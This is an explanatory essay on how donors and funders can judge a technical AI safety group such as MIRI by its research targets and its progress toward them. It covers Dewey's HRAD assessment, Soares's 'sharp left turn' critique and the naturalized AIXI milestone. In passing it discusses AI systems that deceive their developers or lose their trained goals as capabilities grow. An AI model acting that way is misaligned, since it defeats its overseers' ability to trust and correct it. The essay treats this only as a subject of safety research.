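# Judging a technical AI safety organisation by its research targets or by its progress toward them

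## The question and why outcomes cannot answer it

A technical AI safety organisation mainly produces research meant to make advanced AI systems behave safely. Some of these groups study how to give a system the objectives its designers intend. Others study how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check, which *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* lists as scalable oversight. The term excludes policy and advocacy groups. The catastrophe that worries these researchers has not happened and may never happen, so the people who fund, join or run such a group have to judge its work without seeing the final result.

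This difficulty came up in February 2016 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. Wiblin (2016), in *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, proposed asking a panel of experts about one such group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The head of MIRI replied the next day that donors would probably learn very little from the survey about MIRI's research progress.

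MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, it spent several years mainly explaining the problem to others, then took its present name in 2013 and made technical research its main work. That research was mainly agent foundations, a mathematical programme on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Nate Soares was executive director at the time of the exchange and is now president. MIRI (2025) says its technical focus ended in about 2022, and it now works mostly on public communication and governance.

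### The proposal and the reply

Wiblin wrote as a sympathetic donor. He felt able to judge whether AI risk was an important cause and whether the people at MIRI were competent and trustworthy, but not how good their past research was, or whether their priorities were sensible or plainly worse than the alternatives. He wrote that giving to MIRI was "partly an act of faith" for anyone without the technical background. Science funding boards are often in the same position and rely on chosen experts, and he wanted donors to do the same.

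Wiblin's panel of ten to twenty people would have included present and past MIRI staff, people at neighbouring organisations, and researchers in mathematics and computer science with little connection to any of these organisations. They would have answered questions on seven topics, including MIRI's past output, its strategy, whether its staff suited their roles, and how it compared with related groups. Two or three people with different perspectives would then have summarised the answers so that readers couldn't tell who had written what. Wiblin estimated that this would take 100 to 300 hours of work and cost under 1% of MIRI's budget, which he took to be about $2 million a year.

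Other readers questioned the choice of panel. One guessed that the median computer science professor had never heard of MIRI's work, and that people who followed it closely tended to like the idea behind it already. If so, a well-informed panel would lean towards approval from the start. The same reader suggested paying an independent outsider to get to know the work, which removes some of that bias but takes a lot of the outsider's time.

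The forum user Gram Stone raised a different problem. He argued that the survey's organisers should define beforehand which results would show that MIRI's performance was sufficient and which would show that it was not. Otherwise, people on both sides would read the findings as support for the view they already held. Suppose that twelve of twenty panellists called MIRI's strategy sound. An admirer could call that a strong showing for work so far from the mainstream, and a critic could point out that eight informed people, some of them on MIRI's payroll, had declined to endorse it. Wiblin had said that a well-run survey would convince him in either direction, but he had not said which findings would do so. Defining the results in advance takes almost no effort, and the same requirement applies to any evidence about a safety group. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*,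 similarly advises donors to policy groups to agree the indicators in writing before sending the money.

Soares had a more basic objection than the panel's make-up. He wrote that MIRI's published output would look like "round pegs shoved into square holes" whether it was doing its job well or badly. MIRI had deliberately chosen research that suited neither industry's economic incentives nor the pressure on academics to publish, so its papers did not fit any existing academic niche. He doubted that the survey would produce much "Bayesian evidence" about research progress.

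The phrase has an exact meaning. An observation is evidence between two hypotheses only so far as it is more probable under one than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid E)}{P(\text{bad}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{good})}{P(E\mid \text{bad})}$$

Here $E$ is the observation, "good" means that the group is doing its job well, and "bad" means that it is not. A donor might start with a credence (subjective probability) of 50% in "good". If a good group and a bad one would each produce odd-looking papers with probability 90%, the last fraction equals 1, and seeing such papers leaves the donor's credence at 50%. If the probability is only 45% for a good group and still 90% for a bad one, the fraction is one half, and the credence falls to about 33%. Soares was claiming that MIRI's case is close to the first.

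The claim is plausible for readers who know the work only from finished papers, but it doesn't cover the whole survey. Soares limited it to research progress and mentioned separate plans for an independent evaluation of how well MIRI ran as an organisation, so the survey's questions about staff and operations stand. He also didn't address the current and former employees on the panel, who would have known the reasoning behind the papers, though they were hardly impartial. A failing group could make the same claim about its own papers, so a donor who accepts it has a reason to look somewhere other than the publication list but still doesn't know whether MIRI was any good.

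### Two questions, and why they come in that order

Soares then said that an evaluator should investigate whether MIRI had chosen good research targets and whether it was making good progress towards them.

Suppose a small group wants to build a lie detector for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its *target* is a method that reveals when a model asserts something that its internal computations represent as false, including on questions that no human can check. *Progress* is movement toward that method, such as a detector that works in a narrow setting, or a demonstration that one family of detectors fails once a model has learned to evade them. *Output* is what the group visibly produces, such as papers, code, and a dataset of true and false statements. The group has *impact* if a developer uses the detector to catch a deceptive system before release and so prevents some harm.

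Any of these can occur without the next. The group might produce output without making progress, for example by publishing three papers on a dataset so easy that success on it teaches nobody anything. It might make progress by spending a year ruling out a tempting approach, but never write it up. Or it might reach its target and then find that no developer will use the tool.

The same example shows why Soares thought that an evaluator could hardly address the second question without the first. Suppose the group reports a detector with 95% accuracy, trained on answers that people had labelled true or false. The target includes questions that people cannot answer, and nobody can supply labels for those, so the result may be weaker than it looks to a reader who knows only the paper. Relying on human labels may be a harmless simplification for a first experiment, or it may skip the only hard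 part of the problem, and the reader cannot tell which without understanding why the group wants the detector. Soares made this point about MIRI's mathematics. MIRI had not yet reached any of its key targets, so an evaluator had only smaller results to judge. Explaining why those counted as progress usually meant explaining why the large targets were vital, because that settles "which shortcuts are and are not acceptable".

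This makes evaluation slow. Soares thought that judging progress would take mathematically able evaluators a sizable amount of time, and MIRI had put most of its effort into explaining its targets instead. The previous summer, Open Philanthropy had assigned Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk there, to examine MIRI's research agenda. The report was still unfinished, partly because conveying the reasoning behind the agenda had taken so long. Soares meant to wait for it before starting another review on that scale.

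Open Philanthropy matters here because it both evaluates and funds such organisations. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). By November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its review of MIRI, Soares's own group, ended in a grant later in 2016 and is the most thorough attempt by an outside funder to answer his two questions.

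Soares's ordering has a drawback that he did not discuss. An evaluator who must understand the target first will usually learn about it from the group being evaluated, over many hours of conversation, and people who find the case unpersuasive early on are likely to drop out. Soares relied on time as a safeguard, expecting progress to become easier to judge as MIRI reached its targets or persistently failed to. He named a five-year target, which he called naturalized AIXI, and thought that success or failure would also be evidence about whether the targets were well chosen.

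Few of the people who need an answer can commission a review like Dewey's. Soares (2015) reported that 263 donors had given to MIRI's fundraiser the summer before the exchange. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that about 350 gave to the December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, 195 of them for the first time. By then, though, donors were paying mostly for communication and governance. A researcher choosing between job offers faces the same two questions, with several years of a career at stake. So do a group's own managers, who know the research from the inside but still cannot see where it leads. MIRI's leaders began scaling back their alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in late 2020, and MIRI (2024) later concluded that such research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone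 "far too slowly to prevent disaster". They had no final outcome to judge by either, and were comparing the pace of the work with how soon they expected dangerous systems to arrive.

### Why nobody can count the outcome

The usual contrast is with bed nets, which Gram Stone used as an example in the 2016 thread. A charity that hands out insecticide-treated nets can find out whether fewer people catch malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2015), current when Wiblin wrote, drew on a meta-analysis of 22 studies. The five that measured deaths gave a combined estimate of 5.53 deaths averted per year for every 1,000 children protected.

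Researchers testing mosquito nets can count malaria cases directly. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* describes a trial in which researchers followed 30 randomly chosen children in each cluster for 20 months and recorded their cases. Trials can also rank rival products. *Community benefits of mass distribution of three types of dual-active-ingredient long-lasting insecticidal nets* describes a Tanzanian trial that divided 84 clusters among four kinds of net. One kind outperformed the standard net over three years, another did so for one year, and the third added no significant protection. Donors choosing between AI safety organisations have no comparable results to guide them.

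There is no outcome data on AI catastrophe, which would happen at most once, and there is no world without MIRI to use as a control group. Years without a catastrophe are almost worthless as evidence about any one group, since they would probably have passed without one even if its research had been useless. (Soares makes the same argument about papers.) A catastrophe would be informative, but too late for any donor to act on. It also would not show that a particular group had done bad work, because developers might have ignored good work. If advanced AI arrived and all went well, many groups and companies could claim credit, and there would be no clear way to divide it.

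Gram Stone allowed that testing is sometimes possible in a limited sense. Findings about ordinary pandemics are somewhat relevant to pandemics that could end humanity. Similarly, a method's success at preventing small AI failures is some evidence about whether it would prevent large ones. The strength of that evidence depends on whether large failures work the same way, which safety researchers disagree about.

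Funders have worked around the gap. Coefficient Giving says its work on lead poisoning has a natural measure, the level of lead in a population. When the goal is to make a global catastrophe less likely, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Its example is bioterrorism, but the same difficulty applies to AI.

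In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published estimates such as "$10 million to this group lowers extinction risk by 0.01 to 0.1%". Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything near GiveWell's rigour. He said a very rough estimate was possible, but its author would have to make up some of the inputs, readers would disagree widely about them, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more such estimates. Neel Nanda was more doubtful and would accept only estimates whose assumptions about the world were stated up front. These estimates seem best used to show a donor which assumption a recommendation depends on, since they cannot replace an observed outcome.

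Another way around this problem is to measure something between output and impact. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), written by an employee of the company that sells the forecasting tool it describes, asks whether a named outsider will take a costly, publicly documented step that relies on a project's work by the end of 2028. A leading AI company's recorded use of a group's tools in an official model evaluation would count, but a passing citation would not. The author concedes that uptake and impact are different things. The measure suits groups that build tools for present systems. It would have been close to useless for MIRI in 2016, because outsiders were not likely to use its mathematics for years, even if the programme was going exactly to plan.

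Some donors therefore fund only charities whose results they can test. Gram Stone connected this habit with ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds even when the two are equally good under the standard theory of rational choice. If the risk is real and inherently untestable, donors who follow this rule will do nothing about it. That is a fair reply to someone who would fund no safety research, but it doesn't help a donor choose between two safety groups, because both can make it.

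## How the choice of a research target is judged

An evaluator can ask Soares's first question, whether a group has chosen a good target, before the group has produced anything. The evaluator usually writes out the group's theory of change, the chain of steps that would lead from a research result to lower risk, and then estimates how likely each step is.

Take the lie detector for language models again, and assume that the group succeeds in building it. Three more things have to happen before it prevents any harm. The detector has to work on the systems that turn out to be dangerous, which may differ a lot from the ones in the laboratory. Developers have to use it and act on what they learn. And it has to catch something that they would otherwise have missed, since it adds little if a simpler safeguard would have stopped the same system. Write $S$ for the group's success, $W$ for "works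 on dangerous systems", $U$ for "developers use it" and $N$ for "nothing else would have done the job". Then

$$P(\text{prevents harm}\mid S)=P(W\mid S)\times P(U\mid W,S)\times P(N\mid U,W,S)$$

An evaluator who gives the three links probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40% multiplies them to get 10%. Like the rough cost-effectiveness estimates, this figure rests on guesses and is mainly useful for finding where evaluators disagree. The chain also leaves out any route to usefulness that nobody has thought of. Estimating the last link requires comparing the group with others.

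### MIRI's case, as Dewey reconstructed it

*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) assesses highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the core of MIRI's agent foundations programme. Dewey was then leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. HRAD aims for a complete and principled theory. One of its problems is how to assign probabilities to logical facts that would take too long to work out, which MIRI's logical induction addressed in 2016. Another is how an agent can reason reliably about a successor with far more computing power than its own. Together the answers would describe an ideal AI system, ignoring efficiency. Dewey thought the result might look like an improved AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and favours the simple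 ones.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call HRAD one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. MIRI explained in 2015 that it chose HRAD's problems by looking for things nobody would know how to do even if the task were much easier. Its example was a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of filling the universe with diamond. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms, and it would have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knows how to write that program, so MIRI concluded that some basic concept was missing. It compared the situation with chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could play perfectly in principle, and Deep Blue, the practical program that beat the world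 champion, came 46 years later.

Why would such a theory lower the risk from AI? Dewey and his colleagues put more than 100 hours into writing detailed answers, partly in conversation with MIRI. He found the results neither very persuasive nor very faithful to MIRI's views, and fell back on a simple case:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
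2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, and such an account is where to start.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought basic science had an outstanding record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted.

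Soares replied under the post, calling the summary decent but rewriting the third step. He expected any large program to contain trivial flaws. He thought most serious flaws would either stop the system from working at all or make it so plainly misaligned that its developers would not deploy it. He feared early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. In this version, a careful team can see that its system is misaligned but cannot fix it in time. That is easier to believe than a catastrophe from any minor slip, though it makes the case depend on how much time the team would have.

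Soares also put less weight than Dewey had on unforeseen problems. MIRI had specific kinds of failure in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, but it did not match each research problem to one failure. It expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once. Dewey found this hard to reconcile with the claim that MIRI worked from foreseeable failures. The position is coherent, but it leaves an evaluator with no separate link to check between a given piece of research, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, and a given failure, such as an AI system that deceives people.

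### Dewey's doubts and his figures

Dewey's main doubt was whether HRAD's theories would apply to the first advanced AI systems, as the simple case assumes. He put the probability that they would at about 25%.

He could find no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms describing an AI system to explain or fix a problem in a real one, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI, a close relative of HRAD, did not seem to have been useful for this. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but that is a much weaker benefit than MIRI was claiming. He also suspected that any version of the theory that could run on a real computer might lose the properties that made it attractive, and that its concepts might be the wrong ones for describing how a neural network works or fails. He said that a successful attempt to apply such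 a theory to a current AI system was most likely to raise his confidence in the approach.

Soares answered that AIXI was a poor test. He said it had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and that the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. This weakens Dewey's example, but those theories are famous because they succeeded, and a fair count would include the foundational programmes that failed. One reader offered a more modest precedent, temporal logic, which engineers use to state exactly what software must and must not do when several of its processes share the same data. The logic helps even though it covers only some of the requirements. If HRAD could do the same for part of an AI system, it would not need to describe the whole. That would remove some of Dewey's difficulty, but it is also less than MIRI promised.

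Dewey's second doubt was that few AI researchers strongly supported HRAD. Outside reviews of MIRI's papers had been unfavourable, but he gave more weight to Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, who took the risks seriously and knew the work better. MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in its own style, which might explain the weak support. But AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values, so its style had not put them off all of its ideas.

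MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory was an awkward case for Dewey. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance, but few professional philosophers had become advocates of it either. He explained that his good opinion came mostly from talking to the very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD and come away impressed. A lack of advocates in a profession is therefore weak evidence against a research target, but it becomes stronger when the few who have studied the work are also unimpressed.

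These two doubts brought Dewey to about 20%. He then compared HRAD with his preferred alternative, which he called learning to reason from humans. It drew heavily on the writing of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on agent foundations. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system could also check with people more often when it was in an unfamiliar situation or unsure that they would approve. Christiano argued that it would not need to understand people perfectly, because even a very vague understanding is enough to know that they would object to its killing the user. Dewey liked the fit with existing machine learning and did not think the task was many orders of magnitude harder than what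 AI systems could already learn.

His figures are easy to misquote, because each is a credence in a different claim:

| Credence | Claim |
|---|---|
| about 25% | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI systems |
| about 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible, if they did relatively little other alignment research |
| about 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD |
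| about 10% | Mature HRAD would significantly help, counting the other research that people will do |

Dewey thought a decision should use the 10% figure. One alternative can be more promising than another without making the other useless, so he had no reason to multiply 20% by the remaining 25%, which would have given 5%. He also refused to go very low because people at MIRI whose judgement he respected were much more optimistic, and he thought it would be wrong to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%. Both the 20% and the 10% assume that HRAD reaches a high level of maturity, so they concern only the target, not MIRI's chance of reaching it.

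The comparison drew the sharpest objection in the comments. One reader pointed out that Christiano's approach had received perhaps a tenth of the public discussion that MIRI's had, so it might look better only because fewer people had looked for faults in it. Christiano replied that his proposal was easier to criticise, since he was already writing it as code, and that many of its problems would come up for MIRI as well. Dewey granted that the objection had some merit, but found the reasons for Christiano's approach more solid. The reader then noted that all four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's MIRI grant, including Christiano, had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach that used it. Their agreement therefore counts for less than four independent opinions would, though this doesn't show that Dewey was wrong.

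### Why he still favoured some funding

A funder cannot decide how much to give from a credence of 10% alone. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks, and HRAD was poor at attracting them. But other AI researchers and funders were likely to neglect HRAD, so if it turned out to matter, the money would have made a large difference. MIRI could also expand with money alone, whereas most other technical safety work took a lot of a funder's staff time.

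He concluded that HRAD should have enough support to keep producing evidence about whether it applied to real systems, and to give other researchers a chance to discover it and be persuaded. That way, if it was more important than it looked, someone would find out. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right for this, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

One reader thought that even at 10% the right number of people for such a problem was "as many as are available". The reader and Dewey disagreed about the value of adding another researcher because Dewey mainly wanted information, which a few researchers can supply, whereas the reader wanted a chance of solving the problem, which more people might improve. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s highly reliable agent design work*, a discussion of the assessment, contains a third reason for support. MIRI's research relied on a combination of assumptions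 that no other group was exploring, so it covered a possibility that the rest of the field would miss. That argument favours almost any unusual programme, so a funder still has to decide which unusual assumptions are reasonable.

### Soares's criticism of other groups' targets

Five years later, Soares applied a similar test to the rest of the field. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he complained that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him. He then went through other researchers' plans one by one in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022).

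The hard bit Nate Soares had in mind is what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point spread quickly into many new areas, but that the good behaviour it learned in training will not spread with them. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control.

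Soares asked whether each plan would help with this problem if it achieved its stated goal. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agreed that truthfulness would be a good property, but saw no reason why it should survive the turn better than any other goal. Someone who knew how to keep a highly capable system truthful would already know how to keep it directed at a goal of their choosing, and nobody has solved that problem. He made the same complaint about the argument that had encouraged Dewey, that a rough grasp of what people want is good enough. He said this makes the goal easier to describe but does not explain how to point a system at it and keep it there.

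Soares judged John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions more favourably. Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to any mind, so people might learn to recognise them in an alien one. Soares doubted this, but he approved of the target because success would solve a large part of the problem. In total, he counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that addressed part of the problem, one or two others that might help if they succeeded beyond his expectations, two that might add a little safety, and at least nine that assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it.

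MIRI's good showing is weak evidence in its favour. Soares acknowledged that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone whose work he thought would help, so the count and the funding both reflect Soares's opinion. Soares also invented most of the dialogues in the post and showed only a few of them to the people concerned. Wentworth wrote that he had never spent much time on the project Soares presented as his main one.

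### Whether researchers choose problems because they are easy

Soares also thought many people were aiming too low. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what is going on inside a neural network, seemed to him to have chosen "much lower and more achievable targets" than understanding an AI's mind well enough to reshape it, though he still wanted their tools. He was harsher about newcomers who studied some local feature of current systems and called it alignment, which he thought let them persuade themselves that the whole problem was easy.

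Researchers have obvious reasons to prefer a problem they can solve in a few months, and whether it is a good target depends on whether it is part of the hard problem. Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, whom Soares quoted when he discussed their work, argued that theirs was. They were training image classifiers to detect when their training examples fitted more than one rule. If every smiling face in the training set carries the word "happy", the images don't show whether the classifier should go by the face or the word, so it should ask. Gorman said that researchers had to scale alignment down to something they could study now. Armstrong added that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had, at least for the moment, gone as far as they could on this question, and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. Soares thought the technique was worth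 having but could not see how it would keep a much more capable system directed at any goal. Rob Bensinger, who helped him with the post, compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

Soares criticised Christiano's plan to train a second system to report what the first one knows, a relative of the lie detector, because the first system's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Christiano replied that the sharp left turn was too vague to test a plan against. His own group writes down specific ways an AI might gain abilities outside training, such as reasoning about how to think better, and checks whether a proposed method would still work. He listed four such routes and thought none was fatal. He suspected that Soares was relying on an intuition that had barely been tested against evidence or formal argument.

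Wentworth then put the charge about easy problems to Christiano. He argued that if the hardest part of alignment is to state the problem clearly, a researcher who works only on the parts that are already clear may never reach it. Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant that a critic should be able to give examples of a difficulty and show where it breaks a particular plan, not that the difficulty had to be formal. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes one known kind of attack while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He said any deeper pattern should show up in particular cases. Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this.

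In his exchange with Soares, Christiano showed that working on concrete problems can be a serious way of looking for the hard ones. But his defence applies only to groups that search for the case most likely to make their plan fail. Soares was hardest on groups that pick a tidy problem and never ask what would follow from solving it, and Christiano's argument doesn't defend them.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that large consequences are not enough to make a problem important, and that there must also be a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel and antigravity would be very valuable, but he and his colleagues did not work on them because nobody knew where to start. If Hamming is right, an evaluator who judges a target must also judge whether anyone can reach it.

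MIRI partly agreed with Hamming in 2015. It kept only problems that mathematicians could work on productively at the time, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave for a machine to solve later. Soares's 2022 question leaves out the first condition. He estimated that, at the previous decade's pace, the research directions he liked best would take a century to give people enough understanding to align an AI. Hamming might have rejected them for that reason. Soares answered that the field should make many more attempts, and that a hundred fairly independent ones would make him think the odds might be good.

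Dewey's figures suggest that an evaluator can judge the relevance of one target without considering its feasibility, but cannot choose between two targets without some view of how hard each is. By assuming that HRAD reaches maturity, Dewey could ask whether it would be useful without asking whether it was feasible. But the step from 20% to 10% depends on how much other approaches will achieve, and he rated learning to reason from humans highly partly because it looked feasible. Hamming's test also gives different answers for different people, since Christiano had an attack on his problem when Soares had none on the sharp left turn. A group that uses only this test will drift towards whatever it already knows how to do.

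### The judge's view of how AI will develop

Most of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. Suppose, as an invented example, that HRAD has a 5% chance of applying to systems like current ones and a 45% chance of applying to systems unlike them. Someone who thinks the two kinds equally likely gets 25%, as Dewey did. Someone who is 90% sure that the future will resemble the present gets 9%, and someone who is only 20% sure gets 37%, even if all three agree about every detail of the mathematics.

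A reader made this kind of objection to MIRI in 2015. He argued that modern AI was a field of approximations, like computer graphics, in which the useful solutions are too complicated to analyse formally. Soares replied that people could have said the same about the hand-written rule systems of the 1970s, before Judea Pearl and others found a general theory of reasoning under uncertainty. The reader answered that Pearl's methods had replaced those systems in only a few areas, and that neural networks were now replacing them in most. The reader's view of how AI would develop has held up better than Soares's.

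Researchers still dispute whether that counts against agent foundations. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) agrees that events have vindicated Christiano on two points. Progress towards very powerful AI has been much more gradual than MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky originally predicted, and developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. By Dewey's reasoning, this should lower the value of HRAD, but Ngo draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both treated a theory of intelligence as mainly useful for building a safe AI from scratch, and overlooked that it could be used to align neural networks that other people build without it. He is enthusiastic about agent foundations for that purpose.

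Readers of his earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), were divided. One doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those in physics, and thought studying human intelligence was more obviously relevant. He was told that people might have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Another reader, who had supplied the main result behind a well-known paper in agent foundations, said the field had little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. He called it an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserved funding.

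Dewey's preferred target has also had a mixed reception. Developers later trained language models with human feedback, so the general approach did apply to real systems, as he had expected. Ngo objects that the engineering soon became disconnected from the safety theory behind it and contributed a great deal to AI capabilities. Christiano has argued that the technique mattered much less to ChatGPT than critics suppose. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes Ngo's list of current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes, which includes building automated alignment researchers. Dewey's chain does not account for this kind of objection, because it considers only how a target might help. An evaluator who shares Ngo's worry also needs to estimate how much the same work would speed up development of the systems it is meant to make safe.

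The behaviour of current models has not resolved the disagreement between the two sides. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) describes an estimate of the danger that has fallen over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Someone who reasons this way will tend to favour targets that researchers can test on current models. Soares had already rejected this inference in 2022, when he wrote that his view did not predict much more warning before the sharp left turn than people already had. Good behaviour from today's models is therefore about as probable if he is right as if he is wrong. This means that the evidence his critics find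 most encouraging counts little against his view, but also that he can point to very little before the turn that would show them he was right.

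## Progress judged by milestones stated in advance

An evaluator who has accepted a group's target still has to find out whether the group is getting closer to it. One method is to have the group write down beforehand what it will achieve and by when, and then check whether it did. Ambitious research often achieves only part of its goal, so the group should also say what would count as partial success. Setting these terms in advance stops the group from choosing its measure of success after it has seen the results. Gram Stone wanted Wiblin to set terms like these for his survey.

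Suppose the group building the lie detector announces in January that, by the end of the following year, it will train a detector on easy questions alone and use it to catch a language model's false answers to advanced physics problems. Doing clearly better than chance on the physics would be a partial success. A donor who hasn't followed the work can later check the result against the announcement. The group's 95% accuracy on human-labelled answers would not count, because the group has already said that the detector must work beyond its training questions.

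MIRI set itself a milestone of this kind in 2015. It arguably met the standard for partial success within fifteen months, then moved most of its effort to a different programme, and does not seem to have published a final score.

### Naturalized AIXI

In June 2015, days after becoming MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* (Soares, 2015). When a user asked what advances MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years, he gave "fully naturalized AIXI" as the most obvious goal. He meant a solid theoretical account of how to build a safe general AI by brute force, with as much computing power as one wanted.

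In Hutter's equation for AIXI, the agent and its environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent doesn't know what environment it is in. It therefore considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives a program $\ell$ bits long a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing well afterwards:

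$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program, and $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards. The current step is $k$ and the last is $m$. The sum on the right adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards. The alternating sums and maxima give the best plan under that weighted mixture of programs.

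No computer can run AIXI, since there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Soares set that problem aside for now and argued that AIXI would be the wrong theory even on a computer of unlimited power, because it treats the agent as something outside the world that exchanges messages with it. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. An agent built this way could not properly consider what would happen if an anvil fell on its own computer. Soares argued that AIXI's method of prediction works because the reasoner is bigger than its environment, whereas any real agent is smaller than the world around it.

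AIXI also pursues a reward signal rather than a state of the world. Soares said he would not know how to write the program in MIRI's diamond example even with unlimited computing power. Naturalizing AIXI means repairing these faults, so that the theory describes an agent that is part of the world and can pursue a goal in it.

In 2015 Soares spelled out two of the missing pieces, decision theory and logical uncertainty, and referred to MIRI's technical agenda for the rest. In a later question session, MIRI (2016), he listed five open problems:

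1. **Logical uncertainty.** How should an agent assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not had time to settle?
2. **Decision theory.** Given a model of the world and a measure of how good each outcome is, which available action is best? The difficulty is to say what would happen if the agent took an action that, given its own program, it is not going to take.
3. **Induction from inside an environment.** How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent?
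4. **The referents of goals.** How can an agent find the thing it is supposed to care about, such as diamond, in a realistic model of the world, and find it again when the model changes?
5. **Smarter reasoners.** How can an agent predict or trust a system whose reasoning it cannot reproduce, such as an improved successor?

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, covers these under four headings and also has sections on agents that tolerate errors and on how to specify human values. In June 2015 Soares said he would be "thrilled" by concrete progress in any one of the agenda's topic areas, so on a literal reading MIRI could have met his standard with a result that had little to do with AIXI.

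By February 2016, when Soares replied to Wiblin, the standard was tighter, and a satisfactory asymptotic algorithm for any one of the five problems would meet it. An asymptotic algorithm's answers provably become good if it runs for long enough, but there is no guarantee of how long that is. Soares also said he would change MIRI's course if it made no concrete progress.

This was a better milestone than most research groups set. It had a date, June 2020, and a consequence, and it required a result that mathematicians could check. The full target was much less useful as a test, because Soares called five years a "wildly optimistic" timeline for it. He had three researchers at the time, with a fourth due in August. Donors would learn very little if MIRI missed a goal that its own director did not expect to reach, so they would have to rely almost entirely on the standard for partial success.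 That standard depended on the word "satisfactory", and Soares had not said who would decide whether an algorithm met it.

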